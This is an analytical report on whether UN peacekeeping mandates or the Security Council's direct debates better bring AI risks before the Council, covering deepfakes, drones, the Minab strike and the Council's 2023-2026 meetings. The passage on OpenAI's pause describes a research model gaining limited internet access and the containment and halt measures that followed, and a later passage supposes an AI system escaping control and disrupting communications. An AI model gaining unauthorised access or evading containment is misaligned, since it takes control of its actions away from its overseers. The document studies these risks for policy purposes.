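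A mission's report about an AI-generated video probably would not lead the Security Council to make a separate finding on AI under Article 39. The Council already acts under Chapter VII in countries such as the Congo, so it does not need the report to establish that the conflict there threatens peace, and the report would become one more detail of that conflict. Similar reports from several missions might support a broader finding about AI-generated incitement, but only if the videos had led to killing on a large scale, and the recorded cases of false information fall far short of that.

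Drone attacks do more direct harm and are easier to see. Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the head of UN peacekeeping, said in November 2026 that recent attacks in Abyei had highlighted a growing danger to peacekeepers and civilians, according to Global Issues' *UN peacekeeping chief warns of ‘security vacuum’ as Blue Helmets leave Lebanon* (2026). He is not reported as saying that AI guided the drones. A mission can count casualties and collect wreckage, but it would probably need a specialist laboratory to show that AI was involved.

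Peacekeepers may also be unable to reach the people responsible, because a drone can take off from territory they are not allowed to enter. Abyei, for example, lies beside Sudan, where a civil war continues and the UN has closed its political mission.

Peacekeepers can warn villages and shelter people at their bases, but they can jam or shoot down a drone only if they have the equipment. At a forum in Indonesia in February 2025, Colonel Ismael Andrés, a senior official in Uruguay's peacekeeping system, argued that the Council should authorise drones with defensive capabilities, according to OpenCanada. Such a clause would be a practical use of a mandate, but it would protect people equally well from manually piloted drones, so the Council could adopt it without discussing AI.

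Reports on drones could support an Article 39 finding more easily than reports on videos, because deaths are easier to attribute to a drone than to a video. If several missions reported armed groups acquiring the same autonomous drones, the Council would have evidence of a cross-border danger. A general finding about a type of attack would have a precedent, since the Council has already found that international terrorism threatens peace wherever it occurs.

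### The strike in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, roughly 20 times as many people as the drone attack on the UN base at Kadugli.

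AI's part in the strike is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

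The UN has no peacekeeping mission in Iran, so every answer in the table is no. Creating one would change little, because peacekeepers would arrive only with Iran's consent and after the strikes had ended. Guterres told the General Assembly in August 2026 that peacekeepers should deploy only after a peace agreement "or at least a robust ceasefire" (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing by the Secretary-General*).

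Such a mission could interview witnesses and examine the rubble, but the evidence about AI would be on American military computers. Investigators would need the target list, the dates of the images, any recommendation from the software, and a record of how long an officer spent checking it. Without these records, peacekeepers in Minab could confirm that a strike had killed children there but could not settle the dispute about why.

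Council members can discuss Minab without a mission, because the general agenda item on protecting civilians covers wars anywhere. They could also propose an investigation under Article 34, though the United States would very probably veto it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some such votes, but Council members have rarely applied the rule.

The Minab strike complicates the argument that mandates would confine the issue of AI to conflict zones. It took place in a conflict zone and is among the most serious cases in which AI may have contributed to civilian deaths, but a mandate could not have dealt with it. Mandates cover only conflict zones where the permanent members and the host government have accepted a mission, which excludes most wars involving a permanent member.

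### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

If hackers abroad used AI to break into the computers of an electricity company in the Central African Republic, and the hospitals in Bangui lost power, the UN mission would see the blackout and could lend generators or move patients. But it would have great difficulty finding out who was responsible.

Cyberattacks are hard to attribute, according to Security Council Report, because attackers hide behind proxy servers and networks of hijacked computers, and the digital evidence is often scattered across several countries. Private companies own much of the infrastructure. Even if investigators trace an attack to a particular device, they may not learn who ordered it. To hold a state responsible, they must also show a clear connection, such as evidence that the state controlled or funded the attackers, or at least knowingly tolerated attacks from its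 territory. A peacekeeping mission has no power to demand records from a company in another country.

Missions may still see much of the damage. Many host countries have little money or technical capacity, which makes them more vulnerable to cyberattacks.

An Article 39 finding does not require a culprit. The Council called Ebola a threat to peace although nobody had started the epidemic on purpose. A mission's account of deaths in several hospitals could therefore support a finding if the harm was severe enough. The attackers' identity would matter later, when Council members decided whom to sanction.

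A biological weapon presents some of the same problems. A mission would be at the scene only by chance, but this could happen. In September 2026, Global Issues reported an Ebola outbreak in the Congo while MONUSCO was still there. Peacekeepers could keep roads to clinics open and pass on reports of unusual deaths. They could not tell from the patients whether someone had engineered the disease, because that would take genetic analysis. To learn whether the maker had used AI, investigators would need the maker's computer or the AI company's records.

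By then the weapon would already have killed people. The time to prevent AI from helping someone build it is earlier, when a company tests its model or a laboratory receives a suspicious order. Peacekeepers have no reason to be present at either.

The UN has other ways to investigate. At a member state's request, the Secretary-General can send experts to examine suspected use of chemical or biological weapons, without changing any mission's mandate. The Council can also create a mission for a particular weapon. The UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had a joint mission to rid Syria of chemical weapons, and Guterres counted it as a peace operation in his August speech, according to the United Nations.

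The Syrian mission is probably the best evidence that a mandate can deal with a risk far beyond ordinary peacekeeping, but it depended on conditions that would be hard to repeat for AI. Syria had agreed to give up the weapons it declared, the United States and Russia had made a deal, and the chemical weapons organisation supplied inspectors who already had a treaty to enforce. The treaty on biological weapons has no inspectorate, and there is no comparable treaty on advanced AI.

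### The pause at OpenAI

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it now runs its most advanced training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop model output from a training job within 35 seconds of a halt order.

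No UN mission could have observed the incident, because the United States would be very unlikely to accept one on its territory. OpenAI's staff could observe it, and they were also the ones who could stop the training.

Even a perfect account of the incident would not have supported an Article 39 finding by the Council, because a model with limited internet access is far less serious than a threat to international peace. A more serious loss of control might support one, but the evidence would have to come from the company, a government with authority over it, or outside specialists the company had let in.

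A Council member that wanted to discuss the pause could call a meeting and invite OpenAI to explain it. Learning about similar incidents that a company has not disclosed is harder, and mission reports from the Congo or South Sudan would not help.

### The missions that remain

Even to address fake videos and drones, the Council needs a mission in the right place, and it has fewer missions than a year ago. Global Issues' *UN peace operations work to create, preserve peace* (2026) counted 11 active peacekeeping missions in August 2026. The Western Sahara mission closed on 31 October, leaving ten at the start of December. UNIFIL is due to stop operating in Lebanon on 31 December, which will leave nine.

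Four of those nine missions, in the Congo, the Central African Republic, South Sudan and Abyei, have an explicit task to protect civilians. The other five are in Cyprus, Kosovo, the Golan Heights, Jerusalem and the region that India and Pakistan dispute, according to the mission list of UN Peace Operations. The Kosovo, Jerusalem and India–Pakistan mandates have no expiry date, so the Council never has to renew them. Supporters of the mandate route value renewals as regular opportunities to add wording, which these three mandates do not offer.

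According to the United Nations, more than 60,000 peacekeepers were serving in September 2025. If the missions have since sent home a quarter of them, as the UN's cash shortage required, about 45,000 remain. The end of UNIFIL, which has about 7,500, would bring the total below 40,000. This estimate is rough because some troops may have left for other reasons. Global Issues reports that recent cuts have taken almost $500 million from peacekeeping and $96.3 million from special political missions.

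The recent closures had different causes. In 2023, Mali's military government demanded that the mission leave. ISS Africa's *UN peace operations review may struggle to deliver for Africa* calls this the most conspicuous example of a "crisis of consent", in which host governments have gained more say over missions. When the mission closed, Council members lost their regular reports from one of the countries where disinformation against peacekeepers was best documented.

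Lebanon's government wanted the peacekeepers to stay. Its president and prime minister told Lacroix they feared a "security vacuum" along the border with Israel, according to Global Issues. Lacroix estimated that about 10,000 people still lived between the UN-drawn withdrawal line and Israel's positions inside Lebanon, and said their access to aid depended heavily on UNIFIL. In June, Guterres had offered the Council options for a later UN presence, but by early November members had not agreed on any.

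UNIFIL will withdraw during 2027 with limited powers before it closes for good, according to Libnanews' *FINUL : les trois étapes de la fermeture après le 31 décembre* (2026). The Council had recognised in Mali that false stories could endanger a departing mission, so UNIFIL may need to monitor them as it withdraws, though it will have steadily fewer people to do so.

The mission in Western Sahara closed because Council members could not agree. Russia vetoed an American draft that would have reshaped the mission around autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty, and a rival Russian text for a one-year renewal did not get the nine votes it needed. Technology had no known part in the dispute. Supporters of the mandate route rely on renewal deadlines to force members to negotiate, but here the deadline passed and the mission ended, which would also have ended any wording on AI in its mandate.

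### Technology and money in the July 2026 review

In the Pact for the Future, governments asked for a review of all UN peace operations. Guterres's report is dated 22 July 2026, and he submitted it to the Assembly and the Council on 20 August. It contains 15 priorities and 47 recommendations, according to ISS Africa.

Guterres wants lighter and more mobile missions, better data and threat analysis, and technology to counter drones and disinformation. Global Issues' *Can conflict resolution keep pace as AI and drones reshape war?* (2026) lists closing the technology gap among the review's priorities. A mandate clause on deepfakes that endanger peacekeepers would fit these priorities well.

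He also wants mandates to concentrate on politics, security and, where the Council has asked for it, the protection of civilians. Other UN bodies would take over the tasks they can do better. This would make it harder to give missions wider work on AI. If a member proposed that UNMISS trace fake videos to the companies behind the software, another could reasonably reply that specialists elsewhere should do it.

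On 18 September 2026, Guterres told the Security Council that mandates had often failed to keep up with changes in conflict, including drones and AI-driven disinformation, according to RTP's *Guterres insiste em financiamento previsível e adequado para missões de paz* (2026). He asked for steady investment in people and equipment, including means to counter drones, and said peacekeepers in several places still lacked technology that any modern force would consider basic. A mission without such technology is unlikely to have anyone who can analyse a suspected deepfake, so it would need help from headquarters.

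The day before, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of at least three existential problems facing the world, according to *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems, UN chief talks* (Lederer, 2026). In the reported parts of his speech on peacekeeping, he mentioned AI only as a source of disinformation. That was sensible for a meeting about peacekeeping, but it is still a small example of what the critics describe, because he was plainly worried about wider AI risks and had little reason to raise them under this agenda item.

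ISS Africa doubts that governments will carry out much of what the review recommends. The review has no mechanism for following up its recommendations, many member states do not pay their contributions, and a new Secretary-General who takes office in January 2027 may have other priorities. One proposal that would directly affect work on AI is for the Council, the Secretariat and the host government to agree formally on what a mission is for. This might prevent some quarrels like those that ended the mission in Mali, but it would also give a host government an early chance to refuse any monitoring of online speech.

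Lacroix argued that better equipment would not be enough and that the matter was above all one of "political responsibility". A mission with excellent software could still lose its mandate for reasons unrelated to its work, as the mission in Western Sahara did.

### Wider risks that reach a host country

Missions could still address some wider AI risks indirectly by reporting on their effects. An AI system may come into use in a host country soon after its release because, according to Global Issues, new technologies now spread around the world within months.

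Cyberattacks are the AI risk best suited to a mission mandate. A mission can record which hospitals lost power, how many patients died and whether fighting followed, even if it never learns who was behind the attack. Specialists could compare its account with similar ones from countries without a mission.

A mission mandate might also cover autonomous weapons. Guterres told the Assembly in August that AI-powered lethal autonomous weapons were a "looming prospect", and that more states and armed groups were obtaining deadly technologies. Peacekeepers in the Congo or Abyei might be among the first outsiders to find the remains of an autonomous weapon.

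The UN's sanctions panels may be better placed than peacekeepers to investigate AI weapons and their makers. These small groups of experts report to the Security Council on whether governments, companies and armed groups are obeying its sanctions. They can examine wreckage, trace serial numbers and write to manufacturers, so they can follow a weapon back to a company far outside the conflict zone. In 2021 the panel on Libya described a Turkish-made drone that could attack without a data link to its operator, though it did not establish that the drone had killed anyone in that way. Guterres's review treats sanctions panels as peace operations. Supporters of the mandate route would have a stronger case if they did the same, though each panel's work is still limited to a particular country or group under sanctions.

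The UN also has regional political offices, including one in Central Asia that works on cross-border threats. Guterres wants to consider expanding them. A regional office could bring governments together after a cyberattack that affected several of them, which a peacekeeping mission in one country could not easily do. But the office would have few staff and no special expertise in AI.

Loss of control over an advanced AI system would be the hardest risk for a mission to recognise. If such a system disrupted communications in South Sudan, UNMISS would probably report a network failure or an ordinary cyberattack. Investigators elsewhere might later trace the disruption to the AI system, and the mission's record of who had been hurt would then help them. But at the time, neither the mission nor the Council members reading its report would know that AI was involved.

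## Whether the Council's direct work on AI makes mandates less important

Council members can discuss any danger they choose, including dangers that peacekeepers do not encounter. Since July 2023 they have held at least four formal meetings on AI, where speakers have raised nuclear weapons, biotechnology and loss of human control. None is known to have led to a text on AI. If these discussions did lead to decisions, mission mandates would matter much less as a way to bring AI before the Council.

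### Meetings and texts from 2023 to 2025

The United Kingdom called the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023. Guterres briefed members alongside Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Guterres was alarmed about AI combined with nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and Zeng spoke of a risk of human extinction. Guterres also welcomed proposals for a new UN body on AI, and wanted governments to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning autonomous weapons that work without human control.

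The Council acted on neither idea. Governments created a scientific panel on AI two years later, but through the General Assembly. Guterres had promoted a new body elsewhere too, so the Council meeting probably had little influence. By late November 2026, governments had not begun negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The Council's only text on science and technology as a whole came from a Swiss initiative, as the 2021 presidential statement covered only peacekeeping. On 21 October 2024 Switzerland held a briefing called "Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security" (Security Council Report, *What's In Blue*). One speaker singled out quantum technology and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. The speaker expected quantum technology to make traditional encryption obsolete and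 to help armies find objects underground or under water (UN Security Council meeting record). These were forecasts of future dangers, and they could not have come from a mission's reports.

The presidential statement that Switzerland drafted, listed as S/PRST/2024/6 in Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Technologies*, is much more cautious. Negotiators cut the language on the Secretary-General's reports, so members have no regular way to check whether they are keeping their promise to consider scientific advances more systematically.

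The United States held the second formal meeting on AI in December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. Guterres told members that AI's growth was "outpacing our ability to govern it", but that AI was already helping to identify food shortages, predict displacement and clear landmines, according to a United Nations transcript. Greece, France and others held an Arria-formula meeting on "safe, inclusive, trustworthy AI" in April 2025.

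A debate on AI was the main event of South Korea's Council presidency in September 2025, and South Korean President Lee Jae Myung chaired it. The planned briefers were Guterres, Bengio and the Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Because the debate was open, governments outside the Council could also speak. This partly addresses the complaint that 178 countries have no vote on the Council, but it also helps explain why the discussion covered so many subjects.

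Slovenia, Denmark, France and Greece then issued a joint statement on 31 December 2025. According to the Stimson Center, they described AI as an "enabler" of cyber and information threats and stressed that its use must comply with international law, including humanitarian and human rights law. They also urged governments and others to work together to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks". Negotiators had removed a reference to the need to "anticipate" scientific developments from the Council's own statement 14 months earlier. The four countries could use the word because they didn't need anyone else's agreement, which is also why their statement does not commit the Council to anything.

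Security Council Report counted 23 technology meetings from 2016 to 2025, most of them informal, including the AI meetings held in that period. Their subjects ranged from ransomware attacks on hospitals to commercial spyware, and a similarly varied group of governments called them. Russia, which doubts that AI belongs in the Council, held an Arria-formula meeting on low-orbit satellites on 29 December 2025. In March 2026 the United States arranged a briefing on children, technology and education in conflict. Both governments seem comfortable discussing technology in the Council when they choose the topic and are not asked to agree to rules.

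### The meetings of autumn 2026

Council members held four more meetings on AI or other new technologies between September and November 2026, and their new expert group met for the first time. They had held 23 technology meetings in the previous ten years, so this was an unusually busy period.

It began on 2 September with an informal interactive dialogue, a private meeting with no official record in which Council members talk with invited outsiders. Members discussed practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. These uses are the least contested part of the subject, since a government can welcome better early warning without accepting any limit on its own companies or armed forces.

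The meeting on 23 September was far more ambitious. France, which held the Council presidency, invited four speakers: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) had announced that Amodei and Delangue would speak remotely. According to Xinhua, all four thought AI's rapid development brought risks and regulatory challenges.

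Council members did respond to the wider risks, but they disagreed about who should deal with them. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, said that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He wanted governments to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary wanted AI companies to be transparent and governments to get better at preventing AI accidents. Michael Kratsios of the United States said that rapid progress in the most advanced AI was no reason to pause. Russia's Alexander Repkin agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said that each state should decide its own controls.

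These governments were no longer arguing about whether advanced AI is dangerous, as Russia had in 2023. A mandate clause would not have brought them closer together, because nothing a mission finds in the Congo can show whether France's global mechanism is better than Russia's national controls.

The meeting also took place during OpenAI's pause in training, which had begun three days earlier. Xinhua's account does not mention the pause. Members could have asked Altman about it if they knew, but as an invited guest he was free to decide what to disclose. Three of the four speakers ran AI companies, so they had first-hand knowledge and a commercial interest in what governments did next.

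Greece organised the next meeting, according to the Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Statement at UN SC High-Level Open Debate* (2026). Global Issues describes it as an open debate on 29 October about new technologies and maritime security, covering cheap drones, autonomous vessels and cyberattacks that threaten shipping. AI was at most one part of the discussion.

### The expert group

The new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues, which did not identify the group's founders, members or tasks. Security Council Report had proposed a group with the same name in March, so the founders probably drew on that proposal. Latvia held its first Council presidency that month and had made new technologies one of its two priorities, according to the Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026).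 Latvia may have helped to start the group, but this is a guess based on timing.

The group's tasks will determine how useful it is. If it meets before mandate renewals, as Security Council Report suggested, its members could still influence the texts. It would have little effect on mandates if it mainly heard presentations about new inventions. It also matters whether the United States, Russia and China attend, because they can block most of what its members might later propose.

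The General Assembly now has regular processes on military AI, and the UN has its scientific panel, but the Center on International Cooperation found in September that the Council had no systematic way to draw on this work. An expert group could also help with this by inviting a panel member to explain the panel's findings. That would be a modest improvement, and it would not require negotiating a text.

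### The debate of 24 November

Six days later, Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired an open debate titled, in translation, "Conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change". The Chancery of the President of Latvia announced the debate in *TIEŠRAIDE* (2026). One aim was to consider how new tools could strengthen early warning, mediation and peacekeeping, according to allAfrica (2026).

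Guterres went well beyond that topic. He wanted common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks, and eventually an international framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua. He also wanted governments to hold AI companies to account, as they do the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology.

He named three risks to peace and security:

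- AI on the battlefield, where algorithms reportedly influence the choice of targets. He warned that connecting AI to the command of nuclear weapons would be "a recipe for catastrophe".
- AI-driven falsehoods, because parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace.
- An uncontrolled race to develop AI, driven by commercial interests and rivalry between states. He connected it with tensions over minerals, energy and water, and with the concentration of power in a few countries and companies.

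A mission could help with the second of these and see some effects of the first, but it could do almost nothing about the third. Yet Guterres wanted governments to agree on the baselines through the Assembly's dialogue and scientific panel, and did not ask the Council to write them. He said the Council had a "special duty" to ensure that competition over new technologies does not destabilise international peace, but Xinhua's account includes no specific measure for doing so.

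India, which has no seat on the Council this year, called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict. It also said that AI analysis, satellite images and digital platforms could help the UN anticipate crises, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). India was unenthusiastic about a general Council resolution on climate in 2021, so its interest in AI tools for the UN is useful to those who want missions to have them, but it is less useful for judging whether India would support Council rules on AI.

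Xinhua reports no statement, resolution or other agreed text from the debate.

### Comparing mandates with direct work

The table compares the two routes up to the end of November 2026. The column on mandates includes the general texts about missions.

| | Mandates | Direct work on AI and technology |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | False information, hate speech and incitement | These, and also autonomous weapons, nuclear command, biological weapons, loss of control and concentration of power |
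| What members agreed | Wording on false information for eight missions by July 2024; none known to mention AI | One presidential statement on science and technology; no known text on AI |
| Who must report back | The Secretary-General, regularly, on each mission | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |
| Change in practice | Missions monitor and investigate false information, though UN policy requires much of this anyway | More frequent meetings and an expert group |

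The Council's direct work on AI has covered far more of the subject than mandates have. It can also start earlier, because a mission usually reports harm after it has happened. Security Council Report warns that a technology's effects on peace may become fully visible only once it is in wide use, when the risks may be harder to contain. Council members can invite a scientist to discuss a danger before then, and they do not need a host government's consent.

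The advantage of mandates is that the Secretary-General has to keep reporting on each mission. After Bengio briefed the Council about AI in September 2025, by contrast, nobody had to report back on whether the dangers had grown. He returned a year later only because France held the presidency that month and chose the subject.

The Center on International Cooperation sees more value in the debates than this comparison suggests, arguing that they help form customary international law, the unwritten rules that states come to treat as binding. Such a rule needs consistent behaviour by states and a shared belief that the law requires it. When governments repeat a phrase like "meaningful human control" in the Council and the Assembly, they provide evidence of that belief and make it harder for a government to defend rejecting the idea later.

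This argument is plausible for the use of force, where many governments already say that people must make life-and-death decisions. But the September meeting shows that governments can share a phrase and still disagree about what it requires. Russia supports human control but wants each state to decide what that means, so Russia and France could both endorse it for years without agreeing on how to check compliance. The argument is weaker for the safety of the most advanced systems, because governments have no settled phrase for what a company must do before it releases a model, and the United States has told the Council that it opposes global rules.

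Neither the Council's direct work on AI nor its mandates have had much effect outside the UN. No AI company is known to have changed its testing because of a Council debate, and no government appears to have changed its AI laws because of a mission's report.

### Whether the two routes compete

A small group of European governments that also negotiate mandates has done much of the direct work on AI. France drafts the Congo mandate and chaired the September 2026 meeting. In April 2026 France, Denmark, Greece and Latvia coordinated their positions on South Sudan. Three of them had signed the joint statement on AI four months earlier, and Latvia would later chair the November debate. So the governments most interested in AI took part in the talks on a major mandate, but the resulting text does not mention AI. They were defending older wording against American cuts, which made it a bad time to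 ask for something new.

The Council's direct work on AI and its work on mandates show little sign so far of competing for time or support. Preparing a presidency's main event takes months, which might leave a small delegation with less energy for line-by-line talks on a mandate. But the number of debates on AI grew in 2026 while the number of mandates that mention it did not, so diplomats were not choosing debates over successful work on mandates.

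Missions' experience seems to have influenced the direct meetings, mainly by turning attention to AI as a tool. Missions have used AI to analyse online discussion since 2021, and members considered practical uses of AI on 2 September and 24 November. The Stimson Center supports some of these uses, such as surveillance that helps peacekeepers protect civilians, but warns that they make missions more dependent on systems that others can attack. Stolen data could reveal where vulnerable people are sheltering. A mission that adopts the tools discussed in New York may therefore also need a mandate, or at least a budget, to protect them.

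Critics of the mandate route fear that it would lead members to see AI only as a problem of war. The Council's four direct meetings on AI in autumn 2026 already framed it partly that way, without any influence from mandates. Two were about conflict prevention or resolution, and another was about shipping. Only France's meeting on 23 September was about AI and international security in general. This is probably because governments find it easier to agree on a meeting about familiar Council business.

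Guterres did, however, raise wider risks in November despite the debate's narrow title. He is not reported to have done so at the Council's September meeting on peacekeeping. Speakers can discuss the most advanced AI systems in a debate on technology, even one about conflict.

AI could also reach the Council during a crisis unconnected to any mandate or planned debate. In January 2026 members held an emergency meeting on the American military operation in Venezuela, which cyber operations reportedly supported, according to the Stimson Center. The meeting was about the use of force against a country, and the technology was incidental. If an AI system contributed to a larger attack, members would probably meet within days, whatever they had written about AI.

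For ordinary business, the direct route depends heavily on which states are on the Council. South Korea and Slovenia left at the end of 2025. Denmark and Greece leave on 31 December 2026, after which France will be the only signatory of the joint statement still on the Council. Latvia stays until the end of 2027 but may not hold the presidency again before then. Mandates come up for renewal regardless of which members are interested in AI that year. An expert group could give the direct work some of the same continuity if newly elected members took over from departing ones, as they have in the older group on protecting civilians.

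The technology group has met only once, so it is too early to know whether it will bring AI into mandates or draw on missions' experience in its own work. The Congo mandate expires on 20 December 2026, just over a month after that meeting, which leaves the group very little time to influence a text that France may already have been preparing. Whether or not the new mandate mentions AI, it will be weak evidence of the group's influence. The group could have contributed to any wording on AI, but France also had its own reasons to propose it.

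The South Sudan talks in spring 2027 should be more informative, because the group will have had several months to discuss the mission beforehand. Members could ask UNMISS staff what fabricated material they have found and whether they could tell how it was made, then compare the answers with what the scientific panel knows about the systems involved. The United States drafts that mandate, so the group's work would reach the text only if American diplomats took part or at least did not object.
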